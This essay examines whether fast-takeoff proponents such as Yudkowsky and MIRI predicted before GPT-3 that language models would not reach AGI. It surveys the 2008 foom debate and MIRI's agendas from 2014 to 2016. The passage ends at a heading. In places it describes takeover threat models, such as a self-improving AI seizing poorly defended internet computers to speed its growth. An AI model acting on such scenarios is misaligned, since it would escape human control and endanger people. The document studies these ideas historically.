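# Whether fast-takeoff proponents predicted before GPT-3 that language models would not lead to AGI

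## The charge of moving the goalposts and what would count as an advance prediction

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with a modest influence on the world to artificial intelligence far more capable than people. AI-safety researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about how long that transition will take, and in the 2020s the disagreement came to focus on language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Language models improved by steps and became useful to many people along the way, much as believers in a gradual takeoff expected of AI in general. Some believers in a sudden takeoff answer that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of human mental work. They expect AGI to come from a kind of system that nobody has built yet, so they consider the record of language models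 poor evidence about how fast that system will improve. Critics call this moving the goalposts because they think believers in a sudden takeoff gave this answer only after gradual progress had become obvious.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Many writers now call a takeoff fast if AI goes from modest impact to far beyond human ability in at most a year or two, and slow if AI has very large and growing effects for years before it surpasses people across the board. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definitions, which AI Impacts collects in its wiki on the future of AI, were more extreme. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore fast in a recent essay but moderate in Bostrom's book, so comparing old and new predictions requires care.

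In 2018 the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that is checkable against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the economy would grow far faster than it does now. A slow takeoff would at least give people warning. Alexander explains that they could test weaker systems and bring governments on board, while in a fast takeoff they would have to finish the safety theory before the dangerous system exists.

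### The people

The argument became well known through the "foom debate", a 2008 blog exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a fast takeoff, and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual one. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's ability, usually because it improves itself. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. MIRI says it was founded in 2000 and first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

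Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president. According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, he is the primary author of most of its agent foundations agenda, a programme of mathematical research on AI safety. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, has written and edited much of its public writing.

Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist. He is a gradualist only in relative terms, since Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, does AGI-safety research focused on the brain's algorithms. He has become the most explicit defender of the view that language models are a detour on the way to AGI.

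### Language models and the GPT series

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. The network contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the piece which really came next would have had a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text,

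p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where s₁ to sₙ are the pieces in order. Training raises that product for text that people actually wrote.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, quote a passage from their training data in which someone complains about the word "perfume" and says it is somewhat better in French. The next word is "parfum". Their largest model, GPT-2, chose among 50,257 pieces of text. If, for simplicity, we treat "parfum" as one of them, a network that has learnt nothing gives it about one chance in 50,257. The training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is then about 10.8. If the network gives "parfum" an even chance, the penalty falls to about 0.7. To do that, it must have learnt that "in French" calls for a French word, and which one, although nobody set it the task of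 translating. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, because performing them helps it to predict text.

Next-word training is a form of imitation training, in which a system learns to reproduce what people wrote or did. The alternative is to reward a system for reaching a goal, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Chatbot developers now add reward-based training after next-word training, so the term "language model" covers more in 2026 than it did in 2020. The three GPT models in the table had no reward-based training when OpenAI first published them.

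| Model | Published | Parameters | How users got it to do a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | Mostly by further training on labelled examples of the task |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 1.5 billion | By giving it a suitable piece of text to continue |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | By an instruction, often with 10 to 100 worked examples in the same text |

OpenAI trained the first GPT for a month on a few thousand books, using eight graphics processors. It could already do a little without further training. When researchers put the word "very" after a film review and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the likelier next word, the result matched the reviewer's opinion about 80 percent of the time. GPT-2 had the same design, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported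 rudimentary translation, summary and question answering, along with failures such as descriptions of fires burning under water. Brown, Mann and colleagues then enlarged the network more than a hundredfold again in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in a trivia test, matching the best systems that had been specially trained for it. Researchers use the word "scaling" for improving a system this way, by enlarging its network, data and computing power while keeping the design nearly the same.

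GPT-3 makes a natural cut-off because so few people had expected scaling to keep improving language models. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had followed the subject closely, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that he had thought the gains from scaling were starting to shrink and that the result surprised him too. After May 2020, opinions on the limits of language models were partly reactions to GPT-3. If anything, the cut-off is lenient, because GPT-2 had also come as a surprise, and anyone who wrote in the following fifteen months could learn from it.

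### The charge and the reply

Fast-takeoff proponents described a world that stays fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence, while their opponents described AI that does more and earns more every year. Language models then followed the second pattern. A believer in fast takeoff can say this is consistent with the theory, but the gradualists had committed themselves to it and deserve the credit. If fast-takeoff proponents thought language models would not lead to AGI, they should have said so while the models were still weak, when the claim ran a real risk of being wrong. Saying so after the models became useful only shields the theory from the evidence. This is the strongest form of the goalpost charge, and Christiano made much the same complaint to Byrnes in an online exchange in 2023.

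The detour reply is that fast takeoff was always a claim about what happens once somebody finds the right kind of learning algorithm, and that language models do not have it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, explains why the two kinds of AI should develop differently. Language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them strong abilities early but then limits them to what people already know. An AI that learned as a brain does would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and most of the work would go into making it good enough for anyone to notice. Byrnes expects that getting from that point to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research and no more than about two calendar years. If he is right, we should expect imitators to yield useful products that improve a little every year, and those products tell us little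 about the takeoff of an AI that does not imitate.

Byrnes predicts what language models will fail to do, which is more than refusing to update, and he grants that he could be wrong and that the answer should come quite soon. By his own estimate, though, more than 95 percent of the people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He published the essay in June 2025, five years after GPT-3, so it is not evidence of what anyone expected beforehand.

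The goalpost charge concerns only who said what and when, but Alexander has since objected to the detour reply on other grounds. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new kind of system, and estimates a 25 percent chance that an advance as large as the language model will arrive within three years. Progress might then resume from wherever language models had stopped, at about the same pace. If that is right, the detour reply does not support a fast takeoff, even if its defenders thought of it first.

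### The test

A statement counts as an advance prediction if it was dated before May 2020, was public at that date, came from a named person or organisation, was about language models, and ruled out some possible course of events, so that the speaker could have been shown to be wrong. It must have been public at the time because recollections and private messages that surface later are too easy to cherry-pick. "GPT-2 does not really understand anything" fails the last condition, since the speaker could go on saying it whatever GPT-2's successors did.

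How much a prediction rules out also depends on how much a system can change and still count as a language model. Byrnes is unusually clear about this. He says language models will not reach superintelligence even if developers add images, reward-based training or software that lets the model act on its own. A vaguer writer could claim that any of these additions produced the new kind of system he had expected.

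Four different claims tend to run together in this dispute. The sentences in quotation marks are inventions, there to show how the conditions apply.

1. *Current methods in general will not reach AGI.* Someone says in a talk in 2016: "Deep learning lacks several basic ideas, and without them nobody will build AGI." The sentence rules something out, but the speaker may never have given language models a thought. It does not count as an advance prediction about them.
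2. *Imitating people will not reach AGI.* A blog post of 2017 reads: "A machine that only learns to copy human behaviour will never be generally intelligent." Next-word training is a way of copying, so this comes closer. It still fails the condition about language models unless the writer applies the point to text.
3. *Language models will not reach AGI.* A forum comment of 2019 reads: "Make GPT-2 a million times bigger and you still won't have AGI." This meets all five conditions. A giant GPT-2 that could do the full range of human mental work would refute it.
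4. *Language models will become widely useful and still not lead to AGI.* Another comment of 2019 reads: "In ten years every office will use programs like GPT-2, and AGI will come out of some other line of research." This passes too, and it could turn out wrong in two ways, because the programs might remain toys or might grow into AGI.

Only claim 4 states the full detour reply. The goalpost charge starts from the fact that language models became steadily more useful. The 2019 commenter who wrote about a bigger GPT-2 may well have expected its successors to stall as curiosities, in which case the following years would have surprised that person as much as anybody, even if the part about AGI still stood. A believer in claim 1 can fairly argue that claim 3 follows from it, if language models count as current methods. But none of the first three claims implies that language models would become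 useful, so a person must have predicted that separately.

Claim 4 was also awkward for a fast-takeoff proponent to make. In the classic foom scenario, as Byrnes retells it, superintelligence arrives in a wholly unprepared world much like today's, and every useful system that comes earlier makes such a world a little less likely. Byrnes deals with this difficulty by predicting that language models will become cheap, widespread and taken for granted, as mobile phones are now. A proponent who had published Byrnes's paragraph in 2019 would have passed the test outright.

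Fast-takeoff proponents hold different theories, so a statement by one of them is evidence only about that person's view. Byrnes thinks a sharp takeoff does not need self-improvement, and disagrees with Yudkowsky about this. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also describes the world changing radically within months, but through language models and an immense amount of research. The detour reply would therefore not help Kokotajlo. Even one person's view can be hard to determine. In Alexander's summary of the late 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky holds that the first transformative AI will not be GPT-3 with more parameters, but allows that one of a series of hundredfold enlargements might conquer the world.

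A writer's silence about language models also has to be interpreted carefully. Before 2018, few people outside the study of language processing paid much attention to these models, and a 2008 essay on AI that never mentions them is compatible with almost any opinion. The writer may have dismissed them, not thought of them, or been writing about something else. The omission therefore isn't evidence that the writer expected language models to fail, or that the writer had no opinion about them, so it can't settle whether the proponents moved the goalposts. A search of the essay can establish that it doesn't contain the prediction, but the writer may have made it elsewhere.

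## What the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate said about how AGI would be built

In the foom debate, Yudkowsky had to explain to Robin Hanson, a sceptical economist, what kind of program he expected to take off and why. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008, many of the comments, a transcript of their in-person debate in June 2011, and several later summaries.

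On page 25 of the volume, Hanson lists points he thinks he and Yudkowsky agree on, including that people could feasibly reach machine intelligence either by programming it directly, "based on a few big and lots of little insights", or by emulation, which means copying real human brains into computers. Hanson thought emulation would probably come first, and Yudkowsky thought direct programming would. They disagreed most about whether a single programmed AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

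### What Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff mainly because an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year receives money at a steady rate, y = m·t, where m is the yearly interest and t is the number of years. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows as y = e^(m·t). An AI that improved the methods it used to improve itself would add a similar feedback loop to a process that was already accelerating.

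He did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but on page 249 he drew the qualitative conclusion that self-improvement should either die out or explode. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction fades if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, but at 1.0006 it doubles after about 1,155 generations, which can take a tenth of a second in a reactor.

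In this picture, AGI mainly requires an algorithm good enough to improve itself, and computing power matters much less. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a human brain uses and forecast when supercomputers would match it. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was about right on the speed of computers but had probably overestimated how much computing power a mind needs. On pages 256 and 257 he suggests that a mind roughly as capable as a person's might run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996. He argued that evolution had designed the brain badly and that neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, force it to use very inefficient methods. He called his desktop figure a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

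GPT-3 far exceeds that estimate. Its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a desktop in 2008 typically had a few gigabytes of working memory. Yudkowsky was estimating what a well-designed mind would need, and GPT-3 may be wasteful, so its size doesn't refute his estimate. But a reader who believed him in 2008 had little reason to expect the next decade's progress to depend on ever larger machines.

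He did leave hardware one important role. An AI that was already improving itself slowly might take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent many others, and the added computing power could start rapid growth. Even then, he expected the benefit of more hardware to depend on the quality of the algorithm. For a mediocre algorithm, he guessed on page 263 that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI improve only ten times as fast.

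Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to share little of what their systems learned. He wrote on pages 278 to 281 that a programmer in 2008 could get standard sets of examples, such as recorded chess games, but could not buy another program's finished concepts and plug them in. Even two copies of the same AI that each saw an apple for the first time would store what they learned in different forms, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them, so he expected one AI to pull ahead of the others. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible versions and then settle on a standard, after which people can share improvements.

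### Cyc and the meaningless symbols

Among existing systems, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. In the 1980s Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to find new ones. It improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had too little knowledge to go further and that AI researchers overrated clever designs, so he started Cyc to supply the knowledge. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, which he thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's life.

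"Knowledge isn't being able to repeat back English statements," he wrote on page 228. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol, which programmers call a gensym, and seeing what the program could still do. Suppose Cyc contains the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that every capital is a city, so it can infer that Paris is a city. After the replacement, it can still infer that G1 is a G4, but nothing in the program connects G1 with streets, a river or two million inhabitants. The English-speaking reader had supplied those associations. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would play just as well after the same replacement.

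Hanson objected that this was a terrible test of the knowledge people use in conversation, since anyone would become unable to converse if every word they heard or spoke turned into a random symbol. Yudkowsky replied that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in order, but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good ability to start with.

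The symbol test does not settle whether these remarks were an early dismissal of language models, which also take in a great many English statements, because its result depends on when the symbols are replaced. GPT-2 receives text as numbers, each standing for one of 50,257 pieces of text. Engineers could shuffle the numbering before training and the network would learn just as well. If they shuffled it after training, the network would produce nonsense, as Hanson's speaker would. A GPT-2 trained on the shuffled numbers could also continue passages it had never seen, which is more than repeating statements back.

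Some of Yudkowsky's other complaints do apply to GPT-2. He objected that Cyc could not sense the world or act in it, and neither could GPT-2. Someone who thinks words alone can never connect a program with the things they refer to could call GPT-2's knowledge fake for the same reason as Cyc's. On page 241, Yudkowsky describes older AI systems that people had programmed with facts as "only a tape recorder playing back human words".

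But Yudkowsky repeatedly objected that systems like Cyc did not learn. On page 406 he wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn many things rather than knowing many things, and he gave Cyc's stock of parsed sentences as his example of what intelligence is not. GPT-2 acquired its knowledge through a general learning procedure, not from facts people typed in, so it falls on the side of that distinction that Yudkowsky favoured. The Cyc argument is therefore poor evidence that he would have dismissed language models if asked about them in 2008.

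### Hanson's case for content

Hanson defended Cyc because he believed most of a mind's power lies in its content. He distinguished content, the many small parts that people can add or replace one by one, from architecture, the few features that matter most and are hardest to separate. His favourite comparison was New York. If planners built a new city in the desert with a better street layout, few New Yorkers would move there, because the old city's value lies in the huge number of particular things people do in it. He thought minds were similar, so he did not expect one team with a clever new design to leave everyone else behind.

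After the 2011 debate, Hanson wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497). He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources, and only slightly to new architecture. This fairly describes how OpenAI got from GPT to GPT-3, although Hanson was writing about AI in general.

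He was much less accurate about where the content would come from. Lenat planned to code knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to read and learn for itself, and Hanson found this reasonable. On page 341, he called it "pure fantasy" to think that human-level intelligence could be reached by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture".

Yudkowsky responded by asking whether human babies don't get raw data too. Hanson agreed that they do, but said that genes also tell them which patterns to look for and that parents direct their attention. Yudkowsky replied that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that programmers would build in substantially less at the start, though he insisted on some things, such as the ability to update beliefs on evidence. This was the closest the two came to discussing whether a fairly general network could become intelligent by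 learning from a mass of data. Hanson, the gradualist, ruled it out, while Yudkowsky, who believed in fast takeoff, defended something like it. Each turned out to be partly right about what GPT-3 would require. It needed an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson had said, but its general-purpose design acquired that content by training on raw text.

### What they said about learning from text

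Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn from the internet. On page 403 he considers "a small pool of programmer-teachers, and later a huge pool of e-data" sufficient outside input for a developing AI. In the 2011 debate he described a team in a basement that finds the key insights and builds the AI, which then "goes out and sucks a lot of information off the Internet". It could do this because it would already understand what it read. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of an AI "eating the Internet", he meant that it would seize the computers, not that it would read what was on them.

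Lenat and Yudkowsky both expected a program to read only at a late stage, after people had given it enough facts (Lenat) or the right design (Yudkowsky). Hanson and Yudkowsky do not consider, in their exchanges about Cyc, hard takeoff, shared knowledge and neural networks, that a program might become intelligent by learning to predict text.

The debate came close to discussing language models in 2011. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had just published a defence of statistical models of language against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who considered them scientifically empty. Hanson brought it up on page 475 as evidence that language is a mass of messy detail with no simple theory behind it. Yudkowsky then said, "I think we have a refocusing question from the audience", and the conversation moved on to how an AI would take over the world. Hanson cited Norvig again in his written summary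 a few days later, for the point that masses of data beat elegant theories. He also cited Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year, as a success built from many small contributions.

By then, people had already argued publicly that predicting text could lead to AI. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia. Compression and prediction are nearly the same task. If a model gives a piece of text the probability p, an ideal compressor needs −log₂ p bits to store it. Next-word training reduces this same quantity, apart from the unit, so the program that predicts best produces the smallest file. Supporters of the prize argued that nobody can predict text well without knowing much of what its writers knew, and that better compression would therefore be progress towards AI. OpenAI's researchers gave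 a similar reason in 2019 for expecting GPT-2 to learn many tasks. A reply from Yudkowsky to the prize supporters' argument would be better evidence that he ruled out language models in the 2000s than what he wrote about Cyc.

### Did Yudkowsky dismiss neural networks?

People who think Yudkowsky wrote off the technology behind language models usually cite his 2008 blog post about the history of neural networks, which he and Hanson link to in their volume. Others read the post as a joke about marketing. It opens by describing how strangers kept asking him whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules). He said they asked in the tone of "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?", and he called this successful marketing.

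Yudkowsky then recounted the history of backpropagation. The Perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and gave one of two answers depending on whether the sum was positive or negative. It could not learn a rule as simple as "exactly one of these two inputs is on", because no straight line separates the cases where the rule holds from the cases where it fails. Extra layers did not help as long as each layer only added and multiplied, and nobody knew how to train layers that did anything else. The solution, backpropagation, came 17 years after the Perceptron. It works backwards from the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by the same method. Backpropagation seemed so simple to Yudkowsky in hindsight that he would have guessed it took a couple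 of hours to discover.

The next passage is the best evidence that he was mocking the hype. In it, he wrote that backpropagation works well in practice on a wide class of problems, and that a neural network contains deeper mathematics than the logic of "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal", comparing the two to Newton and Aristotle. He was annoyed that enthusiasts left out the mathematics and presented networks as a rebellion against reason. They argued that networks must be the answer because logical systems had failed. He considered this a fallacy because there are thousands of other ways to build an AI.

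In the most disputed sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had also been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. He put the word in quotation marks, explained in brackets that he meant "not yet succeeding", and added that he didn't think this fact supported any particular conclusion. He only asked people to stop calling networks a revolutionary new idea. In the paragraph just before, he flatly predicted that the older, logic-based AI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon, but he made no such prediction about networks.

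The post also responds to an acquaintance who had praised Google's translation program as a triumph of chaos over design, because it had learned Arabic from a huge collection of documents although nobody on the team spoke the language. Yudkowsky answered that the program seemed to use well-understood statistical methods, and that its makers' ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the fact that Deep Blue's programmers played chess poorly. He did not discuss how capable such methods might become.

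The evidence for the harsher reading comes mostly from what Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere. In a reply beneath the post, he said he was "no fan of neurons". He also said that, if it was true that nobody had trained a network to tell whether a picture shows one connected shape or several, he was not surprised, because most networks detected local features and connectedness is a global one. Three weeks later, in a chapter that begins on page 344 of the debate volume, he recounts being asked whether he is using neural networks for his own AI and answering, "I think emphatically not."

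That chapter then lists five ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first is to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best neural network algorithms available. The fourth is to duplicate a human brain, and the fifth is to evolve an AI by simulated natural selection. He concedes that the fourth and fifth would work eventually, given enough resources, but doesn't say the same of the first. This is the closest he comes in the chapter to a view on scaling up neural networks, and it is only implied by the omission.

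On balance, the mild reading fits the blog post, though the harsher one describes Yudkowsky's general attitude correctly. He distrusted neural networks and wanted to build AI some other way. But he objected partly because people who don't understand their AI cannot predict what it will do, which is a worry only if such an AI might work. On page 273 he describes programmers with partial insight or none who create a mind that eventually improves itself to superintelligence, and he calls this the major nightmare scenario. His doubt that networks were a wise route to AGI was not a prediction that they would never get there.

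### A later attempt to keep score

In 2023 a blogger scored the volume's predictions against what had happened since. Using a single document left less room to cherry-pick predictions, and the blogger counted only questions that had strong evidence by then. On each one, the blogger gave the win to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by the outcome. The table gives the verdicts, with page numbers from the debate.

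| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No (228–229) | Yes (226–227) | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, programmed AI or emulated brains? | Programmed AI (26) | Emulated brains (26) | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Will AI systems easily share what they learn? | No (278–280) | Yes (339–341) | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI carry over to others? | No (280–281) | Yes (339–341) | Hanson |
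| Is computing power a main source of progress? | No (257) | Yes (497–498) | Hanson |
| Does an AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Much less than Hanson thinks (448) | Yes (449) | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes, about ten (445) | No (351, 496) | Unclear |

The blogger put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but granted that different weights could produce a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The answer on the need for human knowledge depended on whether language models or AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, proved the better guide to general intelligence.

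Commenters disputed several verdicts that the blogger considered clear. Some objected to the verdict on sharing, pointing out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, and that merging two language models by averaging their parameters generally works only if they began as the same network. This is a good objection to part of the verdict. Developers routinely reuse trained networks and copy one another's designs, but they still cannot simply transfer what one model has learned to another that was trained independently, much as Yudkowsky said of his two AIs and the apple.

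Another commenter asked whether today's chips or today's research papers would have helped more if sent back to 2008. The commenter thought the papers would have, which would favour Yudkowsky on algorithms. There was also a complaint that the scoring was too generous to Hanson, since he had expected AI to need much separate engineering for different skills and should have been astonished that one general method worked so well. A reviewer of the post said that if people still argue about who won after the results are in, the original statements may not have been predictions at all.

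Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 fitted his side of the debate better than Hanson's. He recalled having argued that people design cars without a special brain region for it, so a general mechanism should cover many fields. The blogger searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument, which is a reason for some caution about recollections of the debate. Yudkowsky does make a related argument on page 277, where he doubts that anyone could build an AI that does biological research as people do without building one that could learn many other jobs. He predicts there that such an AI would have broad abilities, but he does not say that a simple network trained on text would have them.

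### Which of the four claims the debate contains

The debate supports a version of the first claim, that current methods will not reach AGI. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights were still missing in 2011, each as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. That implies that the methods of 2011 were not enough, but it doesn't rule out language models, because the inventions that later made them powerful could have been among the ten. Yudkowsky did not make the second claim, about imitation, in what he wrote on Cyc and neural networks. His tape recorder comparison was about facts that programmers had typed in, and he did not discuss training a system to behave as people do.

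Those exchanges also don't contain the third or fourth claim, because they weren't about language models. Yudkowsky did argue something similar to the fourth claim when discussing Cyc. He wrote on page 229 that it might be an interesting startup "as a search engine or something", but that as an AGI it was "just plain awful". He was therefore already arguing in 2008 that a product could be useful without leading to AGI, so the reasoning behind the detour reply is older than GPT-3. But he applied it to a database of hand-written facts, so it isn't a forecast about neural networks that learn from text.

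On page 274, Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that performs a number of tasks very well but cannot handle improving itself, and whose programmers improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He thought this less likely than the alternatives but possible, and conceded on the next page that it would count against him "to some degree". The scenario fits the way language models developed rather well. A defender of the detour reply can answer that he was thinking of a different kind of mind, but his description makes no exception for systems that learn from human text.

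## What MIRI's plans and interviews from 2014 to 2018 assumed about machine learning

By 2014, neural networks had begun to win image recognition contests, and anyone with a theory about the arrival of AGI had to decide what to make of them. MIRI published two research agendas and several strategy updates between December 2014 and November 2018. Yudkowsky also discussed the subject in an essay and a long interview. Someone who thought current methods were a dead end would have had good reason to say so in these documents or the interview.

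### What a research plan can show

MIRI's researchers mostly worked on logic and decision theory in these years, while other laboratories trained ever larger networks. An organisation chooses its work partly by where it can help, so this focus doesn't show that MIRI expected AGI to come out of mathematics. Suppose an organisation gives a 70 percent chance that AGI will grow out of ordinary machine learning and a 30 percent chance that it will come from a better-understood design. If its mathematicians could do ten times as much good in the second case, it would prepare for that case despite thinking it less likely, because the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the first.

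Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's work on machine learning, listed her assumptions in a 2016 talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), and added notes for people who did not share them. She said that people who expected AGI to look quite unlike machine learning might still study machine learning because it was easier to study at the time, and that those who expected AGI to take a long time might still prepare for an early arrival because that case was more urgent.

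A plan shows which possibilities MIRI took seriously, but explicit remarks about likelihood are better evidence of what its researchers expected. Those remarks may not represent everyone at MIRI. Soares signed the 2018 update but explained that several colleagues had written parts of it, and that people at MIRI disagreed about when AGI would come.

### The first agenda

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out six research topics, including decision theory and how to make an AI accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence similar to the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows from the position by necessity. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that works through the whole tree of possible moves. That tree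 is too large to build, but programmers who know about it understand what their shortcuts should approximate.

One of their starting points was an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The learner sees a string of ones and zeros and predicts what follows. It considers every computer program that would have produced the string so far, and gives a program ℓ digits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Suppose only two programs remain. One is 10 digits long and continues with a 1, and the other is 12 digits long and continues with a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the learner expects a 1 with probability 0.8. No real computer can run the full method, but the task is much like a language model's, with digits in place of pieces of text.

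Soares and Fallenstein considered prediction only part of the problem, because an intelligent agent must also act in the world it predicts. Their point was about what a complete theory has to cover, so it doesn't show whether they thought engineers could turn a very good predictor into a general intelligence.

They came closer to a forecast when they explained why the theory was urgent. They wrote that people might reach superintelligence with "poorly understood heuristics" but would be unlikely to align such a system, that is, to make it pursue goals that are good for people. Soares soon applied the same worry specifically to deep neural networks in *MIRI's approach*, where he objected that researchers were making them more capable without a theory of why they worked so well. He considered this dangerous, which makes sense only if such networks might become powerful.

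Soares and Fallenstein wanted to study problems that people could not safely leave to an AI. They gave computer vision and language processing as examples of problems that people could safely leave to one, since an intelligent agent would have its own reasons to improve tools that helped it understand and deal with the world. Yudkowsky had described a similar order of events in the foom debate, where the AI first became intelligent and then learned from the internet. Language models became skilled at handling text first. Still, Soares and Fallenstein's remark only explains why MIRI left language processing to others. They did not commit themselves to a date or a design, and hoped their results would help whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred.

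### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In May 2016, Taylor's *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* announced a second agenda, which half of MIRI's research team would work on. She wrote that MIRI's general research was agnostic about whether AGI would resemble the machine learning of the day, but that recent progress suggested fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general. The new agenda would therefore study what happens if similar methods succeed in creating AGI. When MIRI announced the finished paper in July 2016, it added that the agenda would help most if advanced AI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing techniques.

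MIRI is unlikely to have committed half of its small research team to a possibility it had ruled out. Taylor went further in her talk. Her first assumption was that future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of current machine learning in many ways, and would still rely heavily on something like deep learning. She was not confident of this, but thought it deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. In an online discussion that autumn, MIRI staff called it a relatively pessimistic scenario because it left little time for safety research and the resulting systems would be hard to understand.

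One of the agenda's eight problems bears directly on language models. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a system that has to answer questions asked in ordinary language as a particular person would. It learns from a large collection of questions paired with that person's answers. Chatbot developers now do something similar when they train a language model on example conversations.

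One method Taylor and colleagues considered adds a second system that tries to tell the machine's answers from the person's, while the first learns to fool it. Next-word training doesn't need a second system. Taylor and colleagues recognized that if the second system can assess grammar but not content, the first will learn only to write grammatical sentences.

Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would work for hard tasks, such as designing a new kind of jet engine. To imitate an engineer well, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's mind, which could be much harder to learn than engineering itself. They called the question "not yet clear" and asked for more research. MIRI went slightly further in the July announcement, writing that strict human imitation "probably isn't efficiently implementable".

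The paper, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, does raise a doubt about imitation in a system that answers questions in text, but the doubt is mainly about the resources needed to copy a person faithfully. A language model that had learned from millions of writers could become very capable without faithfully copying any of them.

### Shorter timelines in 2017

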